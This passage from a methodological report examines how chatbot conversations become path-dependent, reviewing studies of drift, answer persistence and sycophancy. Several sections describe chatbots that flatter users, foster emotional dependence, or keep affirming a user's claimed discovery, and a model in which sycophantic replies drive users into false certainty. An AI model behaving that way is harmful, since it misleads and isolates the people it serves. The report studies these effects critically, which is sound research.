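In the first row, the first six exchanges have determined nothing about the outcome. In the second, they have determined most of it, in opposite directions. In the third, the chatbot nearly always claims a discovery, whichever way the conversation went.

A log with a rate of 0.9 could come from the second row or the third. If it comes from the second, half of all conversations with the same start would have gone the other way. A lock-in turn found in one log therefore applies only to that log, and another run might lock in later or not at all.

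As with first replies, the researcher must subtract the variance from sampling noise, which is about 0.006 for 40 continuations per rerun and a true rate of 0.5. Ten reruns are also very few, because even if half of all histories lead to the pattern, they will split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time.

A better use of the same budget is to run many more conversations and continue each only twice. The researcher then compares how often two continuations agree:

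agreement within a rerun − agreement between different reruns = 2 × Var(r).

In the second row, two continuations of the same rerun agree 82% of the time and two from different reruns agree 50% of the time. Half the difference is 0.16, the value in the table. In the third row, both figures are 82%, so the history makes no difference. This design measures how much histories differ in general, but it can't give a precise rate for any one history.

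Dividing Var(r) by p(1 − p) gives the share of the outcome settled by the end of a given exchange. This share is 0 at the start and 1 after exchange 10. It stays at 0 until exchange 10 if the chatbot has the same chance of claiming a discovery in every reply, but rises earlier if the history matters. By a similar calculation, n draws from a Pólya urn settle n/(n + 2) of the variation in its long-run mix, which is half after two draws and 80% after eight.

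The reruns need a simulated user from the first message, so they measure how much conversations with the simulator vary. Conversations with the real man may vary more.

### Fifty points between runs of the same task

Repeated runs of one task vary a great deal. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They split instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing a function or a database query, into pieces. GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per exchange. Each model attempted each instruction ten times, with each attempt scored from 0 to 100.

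When models received an instruction over several turns instead of all at once, their average performance was 39% lower, and the gap between their 90th- and 10th-percentile runs more than doubled, to an average of about 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover".

If that is right, most of the spread lies between histories. But the same spread could arise if each model's chance of failing in its last reply didn't depend on what it had written before. Laban and colleagues didn't branch their conversations, so they measured the total variance but not how much of it lay between histories and how much within them.

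Laban and colleagues do have some evidence for the first explanation. Models often proposed a full solution too early, then relied too heavily on these incorrect attempts in later replies. A gap of about 30 points remained at a temperature of 0, where the software always takes the most probable word and any single reply has little randomness. The researchers attribute this gap to small early differences that grow. Finishing each run twice from its second exchange would be a more direct test.

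Order seems to matter in these tasks, since the models gave too much weight to the first and last exchanges and too little to those in between. Laban and colleagues advise users to collect everything they have said into one message and start a new conversation with it, which makes sense if some histories are much worse than others.

### Restarting bacteria from the freezer

Biologists have come closer to the full design. In a long-running experiment started by Richard Lenski, twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* grow in a liquid that contains citrate, which they can't normally use as food. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that bacteria in one population evolved the ability to use citrate after 15 years. After 30 years, no other population had done so.

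That population may have had a lucky mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier changes may have made the new trait possible. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested this by restarting the population from samples frozen at successive generations. If only luck was involved, early and late samples should be equally likely to evolve the trait. The later ones were more likely to, which suggests that something in the population's history had made the trait easier to evolve.

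The frozen samples are like prefixes, and the restarted populations are like continuations. The two parts of the variance also have a counterpart in biology, where *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* distinguishes outcomes that depend on the preceding state from different outcomes that arise from the same state. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* treats selection, history and chance as three influences that often act together. In a conversation, the participants' tendencies would take the place of selection.

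The trait is so rare that these experiments need many restarts. Suppose a harmful reply occurs in 0.1% of continuations from exchange 4 and 2% of continuations from exchange 8. The risk is twenty times higher at exchange 8, but 50 continuations from there will include no harmful reply 36% of the time. If all 50 are harmless, the 95% interval for the true rate still extends to about 7%. A researcher would need hundreds of continuations from each point to detect the increase.

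An outcome with a rate of 2% will never cross a threshold of 0.8, so the lock-in turn is the wrong measure for rare, serious outcomes. For these, it is more useful to find where the risk multiplies.

A trait can also be rare under one set of experimental conditions and common under another. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question whether the Cit+ trait depends on history as much as its rarity in Lenski's experiment suggests. A recurrence rate likewise holds only for the participants tested.

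The same population also shows how a fixed horizon can mislead. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) examines why the bacteria that couldn't use citrate died out after living alongside those that could for more than 10,000 generations. Anyone who stopped watching before the extinction would have called the coexistence stable.

### Two stances under the same neutral messages

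Chen has probably run the most direct test in chatbots of whether earlier text matters when the recent messages are the same. The study measures relational positioning on a scale from 0, where a reply directs the user towards other people, to 6, where the chatbot presents itself as the user's only support. The scale doesn't measure warmth, so an affectionate reply that tells the user to call her sister can still score low.

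Chen used system prompts to establish either a dependent relationship or one with clear boundaries, then replaced them with a generic prompt and continued both conversations with the same neutral material. The conversations ran up to 36 turns, where a turn apparently means one exchange. To measure the model's stance at any point, Chen copied the history, added a neutral test message, scored the reply and discarded the copy, so the measurements never became part of the conversation. The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, all small and open.

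After the prompts were gone, the two kinds of conversation stayed about 60 points apart on a scale of 0 to 100. The main comparison used 32 conversations, with 16 more as replications. Chen also changed the histories in several ways:

- Removing turns that had disturbed the stance restored the earlier level. Leaving them in and waiting did not.
- Shuffling the turns that had established the stance preserved the gap.
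- Making the establishing phase longer did not deepen the stance after about six turns.

The lasting gap is good evidence that earlier turns affect these models in ways the latest exchanges don't capture. The result for removed turns is not very surprising, because deleting a passage gives the model almost the same input as if the passage had never existed. Only later replies could still carry traces of it, and apparently they carried few.

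The result for shuffled turns means that Chen's "history-carried lock-in" is phat dependence in Page's terms. The outcome depends on what the turns contain but not on their order, at least within the phase that Chen shuffled. If other conversations behave the same way, a count of the relevant replies might predict their course fairly well. If a stance is complete after six turns, a researcher who tests only exchanges 10, 20 and 30 will see a flat line and miss the turns in which it formed.

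Chen's lock-in does not meet this report's definition of a lock-in turn, because no other model took over the conversations and the study sets no threshold that several pairs must pass. The study shows that a stance can last. Because its prompts pushed the conversations to opposite extremes, it does not show how often ordinary conversations would reach such different stances on their own.

One follow-up partly addresses whether the history itself carries the pattern. Chen continued a conversation that already had a dependent tone, under a generic prompt, and 93% of the elevated stance remained after neutral messages. No dependent stance formed in real support conversations between people, where the supporters pointed the other person towards outside help.

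The study is a single-author preprint, and apparently no one else has replicated it. Human raters agreed well on extreme replies (0.82, where 1 is perfect) but hardly at all on those in the middle, and showing judge models the whole conversation didn't improve their agreement on those replies. Persistence also varies between tests. In one comparison, 46% of the relational stance survived, as did 58% of preferences about topics and 78% of facts about the user.

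In short conversations, Chen found the opposite of lock-in. The models returned to a single level, and the effect of one assertion shrank by about 80% per turn. The paper contradicts itself about how this was tested. One passage describes pushing the stance up and then down to see whether the readings differed on the way back, but the list of limitations says the downward half was never run. Without it, the test couldn't have found that kind of history dependence.

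### Drift that settles

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift generally levels off. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a more conversational tone and personal anecdotes. In another, the models played airline and retail customers with fixed goals. At each turn, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a model's word probabilities were from GPT-4.1's. Over eight to ten turns, the divergence fluctuated around a level and did not keep growing.

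To show that something pulls the models back to this level, they fitted the equation

change in D = a + b × D.

When b is negative, values above the level −a/b tend to fall and values below it tend to rise. For Llama 3.1 70B in the rewriting task, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, which gives a level of 14.8.

But b would also be −1 if nothing carried over from one turn to the next. If D were an independent random draw each turn, the value after an unusually high one would probably be lower, because most values are. If a fraction φ of each deviation carried over, b would be φ − 1, so lasting effects would bring b close to 0. The fitted value is therefore better evidence that deviations disappear at once than that some force gradually corrects them. Eight turns also give only seven changes to fit. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders of the goal, b was −2.44, which would mean that the swings get larger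 every turn.

The reminders reduced D for all three models when they played customers, by 6% to 12%. In the rewriting task, the estimated level fell for the smaller Llama but rose slightly for the larger one, from 14.8 to 15.7.

A stable average doesn't rule out path dependence either. Across many Pólya urns, the average share of maroon balls is one half at every draw, although each urn settles at a different share. If half of a chatbot's conversations drift towards flattery and half away from it, the average may not move. Only a comparison of separate histories would reveal the drift.

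### How sticky is a single answer?

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reach a conclusion that sounds like the reverse, which is that a conversation's history can trap a model. They gave Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B sequences of similar questions and recorded whether each answer was wrong, sycophantic or a refusal. Their measure is

P(behaviour, given behaviour in the last answer) + P(no behaviour, given none in the last answer).

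The sum is 1 if the last answer makes no difference and 2 if the model never switches. It averaged 1.31, and refusals were the most persistent.

This measure can mistake similarity between questions for an effect of the history. A model that refuses one question about explosives will probably refuse the next one too, even if the first is removed from the conversation. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that neighbouring ones were unrelated, most of the persistence disappeared. They take this to mean that history matters only in a coherent conversation, but the lack of similarity between neighbouring questions could explain the drop equally well.

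They also ran a better test, which holds the question fixed and compares what Llama 3.1 8B does after different earlier answers.

| Behaviour and set of questions | Similar questions in a row | Same question, different last answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.05 |
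| Sycophancy, user is right | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong | 1.14 | 1.13 |

The columns aren't fully comparable, because the first averages three models and the second uses one model and a smaller set of questions. Still, most of the apparent persistence in refusals is gone. The persistence that remains suggests that the last answer has a real but modest effect.

In a process with only these two states, the influence of one answer shrinks at each step by a constant factor, equal to the sum minus 1. When the sum is 1.59, about 7% of the influence remains after five answers. At 1.20, almost none does. As long as the model sometimes switches in both directions, the share of time it spends in each state in the long run doesn't depend on where it started. The process therefore has outcome dependence without equilibrium dependence, which is hardly a trap. Simhi and colleagues did find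 that answers two and three steps back have some influence of their own, so the influence of past answers fades more slowly in the real process.

The "trap" refers to the models' hidden states. Simhi and colleagues measured the angle between the average hidden states with and without a behaviour. The angle was largest for refusals, and across models and question sets it correlated with persistence (0.78). But when they shuffled the questions, the angles stayed about the same while the persistence mostly vanished, so a large angle is not enough to keep a model in one state.

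These studies suggest that single answers and assertions fade quickly, while a stance built up over several exchanges may last. The second claim is much less certain because it rests mainly on Chen's study. Placing branch points a few exchanges after a striking reply could test both claims by showing whether the recurrence rate stays up or falls back.

### History held in the user's beliefs

A conversation can also depend on its history because the user has changed. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically. A user starts out giving a claim even odds of being true. In each round, she says the claim is true or false, with probabilities that match her current belief. With probability π, the chatbot replies with evidence that supports the opinion she just stated, whether or not that evidence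 is true. Otherwise it reports a true finding at random, which favours the truth 60% of the time. The user then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming the chatbot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that always flattered the user. In the plotted runs at π = 0.8, some users became certain of the truth and others of the falsehood. A chatbot that made random false claims at the same rate misled fewer users, because its errors didn't depend on the users' opinions.

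Each report multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5, so her belief depends only on how many reports have favoured each side and not on their order. It takes 12 more reports for the falsehood than for the truth to make her 99% sure of it. If b is her belief in the truth, the chance that the next report favours the truth is

π × b + (1 − π) × 0.6.

At π = 0.8, this is 52% when she is undecided and about 13% once she is 99% sure of the falsehood. From that point, her chance of ever returning to even odds with the same chatbot is less than one in ten million.

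If an impartial chatbot takes over, however, she returns to even odds after 60 rounds on average. If a new, undecided user replaces her, the chance that the next report favours the falsehood drops from 87% to 48%. The chatbot in this model responds only to the latest opinion, so the history affects later turns only through the user's belief, and replacing her removes that effect. The conversation therefore has no lock-in turn under the definition used here if the tests include such a user, although the original pair has almost no chance of recovering.

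The model is a theory about ideal reasoners, not evidence about real users. It also assumes that only the chatbot's reports can change a belief, while real people talk to friends and lose interest. In the model, Chandra and colleagues found that limiting the chatbot to true statements and warning the user about flattery each made spirals less common, but neither eliminated them.

Real chatbots read the transcript, so the history of a conversation is partly in the text and partly in the person. A simulated user may pick up some of the person's beliefs from the same transcript, but it may not hold or change them as a person would. In *PRISM-X*, simulated users sought a close relationship with the chatbot at a steady, high level, however it responded.

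Whether the history is held in the transcript or in the user's memory also affects what might help. Starting a new conversation removes the transcript, which should be enough if the chatbot's replies depend mainly on that text. But the man with the prime numbers will still remember his discovery and will announce it at the start of the new conversation.
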